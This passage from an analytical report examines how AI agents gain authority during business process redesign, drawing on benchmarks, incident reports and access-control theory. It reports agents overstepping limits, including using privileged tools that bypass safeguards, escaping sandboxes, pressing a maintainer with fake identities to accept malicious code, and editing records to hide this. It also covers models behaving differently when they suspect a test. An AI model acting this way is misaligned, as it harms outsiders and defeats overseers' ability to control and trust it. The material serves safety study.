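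This is Vu and colleagues' view of where the field is going, and they didn't measure how many companies work this way. They built a method for turning agents' activity into event logs that ordinary process-mining software can read. They tried it on a simulated coffee shop in which four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. Eighteen practitioners generated 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures.

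The logs are also evidence against the strongest form of the fourth view. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and skipped that step in four. The order agent sometimes did not calculate the total. Evidently, the person who writes a prompt only partly controls what the agent does with it. A permission is more dependable because the payment system either accepts or refuses an edit to a bank account.

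### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies, that people can lose power without any AI system seizing it. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. A government or company that ignored everybody would stop functioning. As AI takes over more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition drives this, since an organisation that delegates more to AI can outperform one that doesn't, and each handover makes sense to whoever makes it. Officials may keep making the formal decisions while AI supplies the analysis behind them.

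The invoice example is similar, in that four reasonable approvals led to a result nobody chose. But Kulveit and colleagues are arguing about economies and states, and they offer no measurements. Recovery should also be easier in a company than in a society, because a company has owners who can order a process restored to its old form, provided someone still remembers it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include feedback that reinforces the risk but omit feedback that would check it. People form opinions about what is happening to them, and they resist, organise and reverse course. The history of technology makes it hard to believe that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Companies have similar checks. The clerk may object to losing the work, and a genuine supplier whose money went to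 a fraudster will soon call. But that call comes after the loss, and whoever answers it has to know how the company used to prevent such payments.

### What differs from consultants and expert staff

Handing over real authority is usually sensible and often deliberate. Finance managers don't want to decide how to match each invoice, for example. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because busy managers can't interfere much, which leads their subordinates to show more initiative.

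In Aghion and Tirole's model, people who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, which gives the boss a reason to stay out of the way. That reason probably doesn't carry over to agents. The accounts-payable agent will read the log however often the manager rejects its proposals. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating is that people value having a say and will take a job more readily, or for less pay, if they get one. A program doesn't need that inducement. The remaining benefit is saving the manager's time, which is a good reason to rely on an agent but a weaker case than the one for relying on people.

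Companies have also long lived with consultants who redesign their processes and experts whom nobody else can check. An agent is in some ways better than both, because its instructions are written down and its actions are logged. The manager may never have understood the old process as well as an E of 0.8 implies, since only the clerk knew about the telephone calls.

Holders of the fourth view reply that agents will redesign processes much faster. A company might hire a consultant to do it every few years, whereas Vu and colleagues expect redesign to become continuous. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both overload and urgency make a manager more likely to approve a proposal without studying it, so faster redesign should shift real authority to the agent. This follows from the theory, but it is a prediction, and the companies in question have only begun to let agents redesign processes.

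The argument from scale is that a single edit to a shared prompt can change how a company handles every invoice the next morning, a much wider effect than one person misreading one instruction. If several companies use the same agent, the same mistake may appear in all of them. But the coffee-shop logs suggest that agents don't follow instructions that uniformly, which might limit the damage but would also make it harder to spot.

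There is better evidence that people forget how to do the work. When a consultant redesigns a process and leaves, the company's staff run it and stay in practice, but an agent that both designs and runs a process leaves them little to practise on. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm that stopped using software that automated its fixed-asset accounting (keeping track of what buildings and equipment are worth). The software had seemed to work well, but according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, once it was gone the accountants couldn't do the task and clients had serious problems.

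*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on skill loss in accounting, describes how this happens. Reliance on automation made workers and the organisation complacent. Workers paid less attention to what the software was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the output. Workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill. A manager whose E has fallen to 0.1 may still believe it is 0.8, which is worrying for anyone who depends on that manager's approval.

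This case study is good evidence that such a loss can happen to trained professionals doing routine office work, but it can't show how common the problem is. The software in it only carried out a procedure. We can infer, though the study doesn't show, that an agent that keeps rewriting the procedure should make people's knowledge go out of date faster, because even someone who remembered the old process perfectly would be wrong about the new one.

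### Keeping people able to run and judge the process

The remedies mostly aim to keep E from falling. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that companies have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but he sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails. By that standard, the manufacturer can let its staff forget how to type in invoices, but not how to tell whether a bank account is genuine, as long as a reviewer and a finance manager still answer for every payment.

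The company could keep that skill by continuing to use it. If it gave a clerk one in 20 of the mismatched invoices, including the telephone call, the clerk would handle about 18 a month. Only those invoices would take longer. Fraud is too rare for 18 calls a month to show how much of it the calls prevent, but someone would still know that the calls exist and what suppliers say.

The company could also put the person who approves changes closer to the work. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) predicts a smaller gap between authority and knowledge where the same people hold both. The head of accounts payable would probably have asked about the three-day wait before agreeing to remove it. But segregation of duties favours an approver with some distance from the process and no stake in its speed. The paper adds that where an organisation has no real control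 over how it uses a supplier's model, limiting its dependence may matter more than refining its internal review.

Giving the manager better evidence would also help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager accepts proposals without checking them only because the subordinate's favourite never leaves the company worse off than doing nothing. In a variation where one project would lose money, an uninformed manager can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that project out with evidence the manager can verify. The finance manager could likewise reject any redesign that comes without verifiable evidence that no one party can both change a bank account and get it paid. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on economic research finding that advocates give selective information and that competition between opposing advocates limits this. The clerk is the obvious opponent here, so the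 company could ask the clerk to argue against each proposal that removes a step of the clerk's work.

Limits on permissions are still necessary. In this section's opening example, the agent needed a forged invoice, an obedient clerk and an obedient reviewer to misdirect any money. An agent that can edit the supplier file itself needs much less help. The manufacturer would do best to deny the agent that permission and also stop it from writing the clerk's instructions, which means paying people to do some work that the agent could do faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to weaken this kind of restraint, because a rival that hands over both will have lower costs, at least until something goes wrong.

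## Do agents take more authority than their work needs?

The accounts-payable agent in the invoice example proposed whatever would cut waiting times, and the finance manager agreed. It never sought authority for its own sake. If all agents behaved like that, companies would mainly need to make better decisions about what authority to grant. But an agent may also seek authority that its work doesn't require, and the right remedy depends on why.

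An agent may take more authority than its work needs because doing so is convenient. Under pressure to finish, it uses whatever power gets the job done soonest, much as an employee might borrow an administrator's login when the normal system is down. Authority may also grow more slowly through drift, when an agent that stores memories and skills keeps a shortcut that worked once and applies it where nobody intended. The most worrying possibility is that an agent deliberately seeks authority because it would help with its goals later.

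| Cause | When the agent takes excess authority | A test that should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | When the ordinary route fails or is slow | Repair the ordinary route |
| Drift | More often as memories and skills build up | Give the same task to a copy with an empty memory |
| Pursuit of power | Even when the present task gains nothing from it | Offer a power the task can't use, then ask for it back |

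A single incident rarely shows why an agent took more authority than it needed. An agent seeking power could wait for a tool to fail and use the failure as an excuse, and an agent trying only to finish its task might still hide what it had done. To tell the causes apart, researchers need to run comparisons that change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

### Why most goals might favour power

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that capable AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in some respects. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and stays switched on, so one that plans well enough will try to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers counteract this. Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess, which would resist being turned off because it can't win games while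 off.

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this idea in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They measured an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In a simple example, one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice between two. If an agent's goal ranks the three outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door two times out of three. If being switched off is one outcome and staying on leaves 99 others within reach, 99 out of 100 such goals favour staying on.

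The theorem extends this to more complicated environments, under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent's reward depends on which states it reaches.
- The agent acts optimally, so no other way of acting would earn it more.
- The options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow the other, once someone relabels the states.
- "Most goals" means most relabellings of a given reward function, each counted equally.
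- For claims about where the agent ends up in the long run, it must value distant rewards almost as much as near ones.

Agents built on language models don't fit these conditions well. They are far from optimal, and their goals come from training rather than a random draw, and training may penalise grabbing access. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing a system's settings can redirect it towards different goals. This makes the result more relevant to trained systems, but it still describes most settings and doesn't identify which ones a particular training process produces.

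A company redesigning a workflow can look at the goal it actually set and skip the question about most goals. If the agent's objective is to reduce delays, taking over a step from a person usually improves its score, because the wait for that person disappears. The score includes no penalty for the authority the agent gains.

### Choosing among tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose powerful tools when ordinary ones are enough. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, an agent has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it alone. Three are ordinary tools. The others have broader access, make more lasting changes or skip safeguards. Two language models, and then human reviewers, checked that every tool was sufficient.

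In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual validation, notifications and audit log. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and bypasses all of that.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a harmless error unrelated to whether the tool is suitable, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

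Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the business scenarios, Claude never did it and GPT-5.2 did it 9.2% of the time.

Repeated failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to use a powerful tool. It chose one first in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35.

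The most likely excesses for most models were using administrator-level access and bypassing validation and approval. The least likely was acting on more people or systems than the task involved. Qwen3.5-397B bypassed safeguards in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered the chance, but widened its scope in only 13.1%. GPT-5.2 bypassed safeguards in 5.2%, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal for a company worried about agents removing checks.

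General safety training is a poor substitute for training on privilege. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On one small model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because a task like updating an employee's manager gives the agent no reason to refuse. When the researchers instead rewarded Qwen3-8B for sticking with ordinary tools, its rate of over-privileged tool use fell to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

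### Labelling tools by their privilege

Perhaps the models lacked information about which tools were more powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. Three of the four researchers had designed elastic least privilege, the scheme that assigns costs to authority. The team ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels did not restrict which tools the agent could use.

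On Qwen3.5-397B, the privilege labels cut over-privileged selection from 38.4% to 19.1%, the largest percentage-point drop for any model. Control labels in the same format gave each tool's typical response time instead. They didn't measurably reduce the rate on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it by 12.1 points. The reduction therefore came from the privilege information in the labels.

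But much of the improvement came from agents delaying their use of powerful tools rather than avoiding it. The benchmark counts this use as premature only until an agent has tried every ordinary tool once, even though each of those tools would have worked on a second call. On Qwen3.5-397B, premature use fell by 19.3 points, while use after trying all the ordinary tools once rose by 15.1. The labels worked better with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same level.

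| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Used one at any point, with labels and instruction | Finished without one, with labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

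The first column of figures can be misleading without the second. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained by the benchmark's own measure, but it eventually used a powerful tool in seven out of eight scenarios.

With no labels or instruction, Claude completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any route, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported failure. Many companies would prefer a reported failure to an agent that bypasses the personnel system, but someone has to deal with the unfinished work. A manager who gets tired of doing so may give the agent more permissions.

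The follow-up is also good evidence about causes. The researchers repeated the test with the failures removed on the three small models they ran locally. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With failures, they did so prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, used one in 12.9% of scenarios either way, because it almost never turned to a powerful tool after an error. An agent that picked its first tool at random would pick a powerful one half the time, but in the main test none of the eight models picked one first in more than 13% of scenarios. These agents start out preferring less power, and most of them often abandon that preference when something goes wrong. That is what we would expect if they used powerful tools for convenience. If they had a general appetite for power, they should have chosen powerful tools more often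 at the start.

The scenarios are short, though, and a powerful tool gives the agent no benefit beyond the current task. They also test which existing permission an agent uses, whereas an agent that redesigns a workflow can propose new ones and may also write the tool descriptions. Parkinson and colleagues found that labels still helped two small models when 30% of the costs were random, but they insist that labels must come from a source that the agent's input can't change.

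### Drift in agents that keep what they learn

The agents in ToolPrivBench start every scenario afresh, whereas a self-modifying (or "self-evolving") agent can carry over what it learned from earlier tasks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround and forgets it, while the other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and applies the skill in later workflows. A model trained on records of those workflows might then learn the same workaround. In the agent that stores the skill, convenience explains the first use and drift explains the later ones.

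An agent can also store a skill without the conditions attached to it. After standing in once for a sick clerk, it might note only "correct the record when details don't match", leaving out both the illness and the manager's permission. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a test that links unauthorised actions to agents' false memories of having permission. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, makes the general point that evidence of a change's usefulness is not permission to use it more widely. It also distinguishes the right to store something from the right to let it guide later decisions. A company might sensibly let its agent remember the exception but not treat it as an instruction.

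It is less clear how often this happens. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) credits Shao and colleagues with the first empirical evidence that agents "misevolve", or develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience without guidance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* likewise reports that experience from harmless tasks can make agents that browse the web or control a body less safe, even without an attacker. But these findings don't measure how fast agents gain authority, because an agent can become less safe without gaining any, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests.

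Lin and colleagues measured whether bad changes survive by trying 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself. All 40 malicious changes persisted, and the system's built-in security scanner blocked one. The changes all came from a simulated attacker, so the result is little evidence of how often an agent would drift unaided. But it suggests that the agent's own learning process won't remove a bad change, however it got in. Lin and colleagues describe a "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the agent's library through every later version. This is privilege creep in the skill library, which access reviews miss because they cover only permission lists.

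Under their definition, a self-evolving agent must decide for itself when and what to change, with no person approving each step. The accounts-payable agent does not meet this definition because the finance manager approved every redesign. Findings about unsupervised agents may therefore overstate the drift in a company that checks each change, but only to the extent that its approvals catch problems.

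### Agents that went beyond their task

The clearest recent case of agents exceeding their authority comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

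In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

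| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, which resembles the failing tools in ToolPrivBench on a larger scale. But in other runs the agent did the same despite having the instructions it needed, so obstruction only partly explains the behavior. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.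 The invoice company made a similar assumption when it didn't tell its agent that phone calls to suppliers mattered.

The incident falls somewhere between convenience and the pursuit of power. The agent acquired false identities and sought access to other people's machines, and when someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Omohundro predicted behaviour like this, arguing that a system will seek resources and avoid interference because both help it reach its goal. But AISI had set the goal, and the report describes no attempt to gather power for use after the challenge, so concealment alone doesn't prove that an agent has ambitions of its own.

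In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes agents that defeat their security controls from agents that have more authority than anyone meant to give them. He puts an OpenAI incident from the same summer in the first group, because models there circumvented their isolation and reached other organisations' systems. At AISI, the sandbox (a closed test environment) held, but the agents had more authority than intended. Workflow redesign is more likely to give agents unintended authority than to lead them to defeat controls, since the company itself supplies the access.

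Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. That is reassuring about severe incidents, but such a search would not look for an agent that made a procedure slightly more dependent on itself.

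Figures from ordinary use are lower than those from tests. Anthropic said its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses), and that these were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. Long tasks involve many completions, so the share of tasks affected can be much higher. If a task took 500 completions and oversteps occurred independently, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 5% of tasks.

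### Models that suspect a test

Newer models stay within bounds more often in tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had found the model less likely to leave its sandbox. According to Help Net Security, in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

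This could mean that better training has largely fixed the problem, or that the newer models more often realise they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point about the models that behaved better than Mythos 5 when the two organisations investigated the July incident.

Suspicion of being tested is common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic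 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never oversteps when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean it overstepped in about 5.4% of the rest. If it was suspicious in 96%, it would have overstepped in about 78% of the rest. This calculation is rough, and the 43% and 96% come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate of what Mythos 5.2 does in a real company. But the results differ so much that we can learn little from a low score until someone measures the effect of suspicion.

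Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real will suffer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right for business use too, because an agent that can convince itself that a target isn't real could presumably also convince itself that an approval is a formality.

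### The study that would settle more of this

None of the work described here follows one agent's permissions through repeated redesigns of a real business process. ToolPrivBench gives an agent five turns, the unsanctioned actions at AISI took place over four days, and the surveys of self-modifying agents mostly concern changes agents make to themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* calls for evaluations that span a series of changes, because a single score can't show whether a problem returns when the agent resumes learning.

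A suitable study could take a process such as accounts payable and let an agent redesign it 20 times. After every accepted change, the researchers would record the agent's permissions and everything it could now cause through the staff and programs that act on its output. The study could use the four levels at which Gong and colleagues suggest examining a self-improving system: its state at one moment, each accepted update, the cumulative path of the updates, and what later versions inherit.

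The researchers would have to distinguish authority the work needs from authority the agent prefers to have, and ToolPrivBench shows how. For each bottleneck, they would make sure that several changes could remove the delay equally well but only some gave the agent more authority. With mismatched invoices, for instance, the clerk could handle each one on the day it arrives, or the agent could edit the supplier file. If the agent kept choosing changes that gave it more authority, the needs of the work couldn't explain its choices.

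Different versions of the study would then test the three causes. Only some agents would have tight deadlines, and only some would keep their memories between redesigns. The researchers would also offer some agents a power that no step in the process uses, and later ask for it back. For comparison, human consultants would redesign the same process, since people also propose changes that make their own jobs easier.

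The study would need to be large. Suppose agents without memories chose a needlessly powerful redesign 5% of the time and agents with memories did so 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 430 decisions from each group, and more in practice because decisions about the same process aren't independent. No company redesigns its accounts that often, so most of the study would have to use simulations built from event logs. The simulations would miss anything the logs leave out, such as the clerk's telephone calls, unless the researchers also interviewed the staff.

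The researchers would therefore need to include a few live processes, to check whether the simulated results hold up and to give the agent fewer signs of a test. Managers could still reject any dangerous change, because the researchers would count the agent's proposals as well as the changes the company accepted.

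## Can the authority a redesign creates be calculated before approval?

Every control described so far works only if a person or program can tell whether a change gives an agent more authority. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. They found that no method works for every system, but fast methods exist for systems with simple, fixed rules.

### The access matrix and the safety question

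*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists that subject's rights to that object, such as "read" or "own". Subjects also count as objects, so one subject can have rights over another.

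The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they all do, performs a short list of basic operations. These operations can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could enter a particular right in a cell that lacked it. Any useful system lets people pass on some rights, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before posing the question. The finance manager can approve any permission for the agent, so the answer is always yes while the manager is in the matrix. Removing the manager changes the question to what the agent can obtain without further approval, which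 the manager needs to know before signing.

### Why no method works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The proof translates each part into the access matrix:

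- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
- The machine's current state becomes one more right, which belongs to the subject where the machine is working.
- Each move becomes a command that tests for the old state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
- When the machine moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates another subject.

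The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every possible machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can answer every safety question.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but this result stands. They also proved it for a question they consider more natural, which is whether a right can ever appear in a cell that lacked it at the start.

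The proof rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a particular company may still be able to get an answer for its own system. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people write grammars for real languages and prove them unambiguous.

### Systems with an answer

Harrison and colleagues identified some restrictions that make the question decidable, and Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* lists others found later.

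| Restriction on the rules | Does a method exist? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one basic operation | Yes, but no known method is fast for every such system |
| Nobody can create subjects or objects | Yes, but it is probably too slow for large systems |
| Nobody can delete or destroy anything | Only if each command tests for a single right |
| A new subject never has more rights than its creator, and types of subject can't create each other in a loop | Yes |
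| Rights move only by the take-grant rules | Yes, and it is fast |

The rule about new subjects resembles the advice that an agent should give its helpers fewer permissions than it has. Following this advice limits damage and, combined with the ban on loops, can also make a system possible to analyse.

The take-grant model represents permissions as a graph, with an arrow from each holder to whatever the right applies to. A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give that thing any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new items and give up rights, and these four rules never change. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that the safety question, whether a subject could ever gain a given right, can be answered in time proportional to the graph's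 size.

If everyone in the graph is a subject and cooperates, one subject can obtain another's right whenever a chain of take and grant arrows connects them. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) illustrates why the direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose an agent can grant rights to a helper but can't take any from it. The agent creates an empty folder and grants the helper the right to put rights into it. The helper puts one of its own rights in the folder, and the agent takes it out. So a link that a company set up to pass authority down to a helper can also pass authority back up.

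Snyder also worked out when a subject can steal a right, that is, obtain it without any owner granting it. Someone can still trick an owner into passing on a different right that makes the theft possible. Snyder's other result gives the smallest number of subjects who must act for a transfer to take place. Segregation of duties is meant to keep that number above one.

### Fixed rules and rules that the agent writes

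In every case where the calculation is fast, the designers fixed in advance the rules for how permissions can change. A redesign changes those rules. If a person approves each new rule, the company can repeat the calculation with that rule included before the rule takes effect.

If the agent can put any rule into effect by itself, then in the worst case it can gain any right, because it could write a rule that grants it. If the company instead automatically accepts any rule that passes some test, whether the agent can gain a particular right may depend on what a program built out of those rules eventually does, as in the Turing machine proof. No method can settle that in every case. A company that wants to calculate an agent's authority should therefore not let the agent change the rules for changing permissions.

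Two recent papers apply undecidability to agents themselves. *SoK* (2025) points out that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use can run any program, so no algorithm can always predict whether it will take a particular sensitive action, and concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the agent's memory and running time makes the answer computable, but computing it is still impractical in general, even with a full description of the agent. The paper also shows that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together.

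These results concern what an agent will do. If the rules are simple enough, a company can instead calculate what the agent could do if it took every action open to it, without predicting the model's behaviour. *SoK*'s conclusion is therefore too strong, although this worst case will often be worse than what the agent is likely to do.

### The invoice process as a graph

In the invoice example, the graph has an arrow from each party to whatever that party can change, and from each thing to whatever depends on it. Someone who controls the bank account on file, the draft payment and the release can send money to a false account. To find what the agent can reach, an analyst lists everything it can change directly, then keeps adding anything the listed items are enough to determine until the list stops growing.

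The agent controls the draft from the start. The table shows who controls the rest after each change.

| Latest change | Account on file | Release under €2,000 | Release above €2,000 | Whose help the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clerk | Reviewer | Reviewer | Clerk and reviewer |
| Agent corrects supplier records | Agent | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Small payments go out without review | Agent | Fixed exception rules | Reviewer | Reviewer, because the rules flag new bank accounts |
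| Agent decides what is an exception | Agent | Agent | Reviewer | Nobody under €2,000; a reviewer above it |
| Agent writes the reviewers' instructions | Agent | Agent | Reviewer who checks a file the agent can edit | Nobody, if reviewers follow the instructions |

Letting the agent decide what counts as an exception completes the path for small payments, and letting it write the reviewers' instructions completes the path for large ones. A graph of permissions alone would omit the second path because it runs through a person. Bishop describes a separate set of rules for such links, which trace where information can flow without any transfer of rights.

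*AuthorityLens* (2026) applies a similar calculation to real agent systems by finding the smallest groups of parties that can jointly bring about an outcome. Two configurations of the coding agent OpenCode had the same smallest groups for every outcome, although their workflows and permissions differed. The paper also notes that a system may require approval for a request while leaving another route to the same result open. It therefore makes sense to work backwards from the outcomes the company wants to prevent, because two procedures that look different may give an agent the same authority.

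The finance manager could also have used the graph to examine the four changes before approving any of them. They allow 16 combinations, including the original procedure. Five of these let the agent divert a payment immediately, and all five include letting it correct supplier records. Together, that change and control of the reviewers' instructions are enough. Letting the agent correct supplier records was therefore the most dangerous approval, although it came first, months before any path to diverting a payment was complete. The manager could have refused it or accepted it only with a permanent ban on the changes that make it dangerous.

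If the agent can wait, the path for small payments opens one change earlier than in the table, as soon as those payments go out without review. The exception rules flag a supplier whose bank details changed in the past 30 days. If a supplier bills every three months, the agent could replace the supplier's account number just after one payment, and the flag would lapse before the next invoice. An analyst would find this only by including time in the graph.

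### Segregation of duties as a formula

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give segregation of duties an exact form. They write a policy as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

where p₁ to pₙ are the permissions that a sensitive task requires and k is a number from 2 to n. A system satisfies the policy if no group of k − 1 users has all n permissions between them, so the task needs at least k people.

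Li and colleagues apply this to Clark and Wilson's purchasing example. The four permissions are to place an order, record the invoice, confirm the goods and authorise payment. One policy requires at least three people for all four, and another requires at least two for ordering and paying. Suppose Alice can confirm goods and authorise payment, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so they satisfy the two-person policy. But together they have all four permissions, which breaks the three-person policy.

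Checking such policies is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of groups an analyst may have to examine. In a company with 1,000 users, a two-person policy requires checking 1,000 individuals, a three-person policy about 500,000 pairs, and a four-person policy about 166 million groups of three. Most companies rarely need more than two or three people for a task, so their policies take little computation to check.

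Companies often enforce these policies indirectly by declaring two roles mutually exclusive. Software can quickly confirm that nobody has both roles. It is much harder to confirm that a list of exclusive roles enforces the policy behind it, and Li and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete even for two-person policies. A list that enforces the policy can also stop doing so when a role gains permissions. In the invoice example, a rule that nobody may be both records clerk and payment reviewer would hold throughout, because the agent has neither role.

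For the manufacturer, the natural policy is

ssod⟨{edit bank details, draft payment, release payment}, 2⟩

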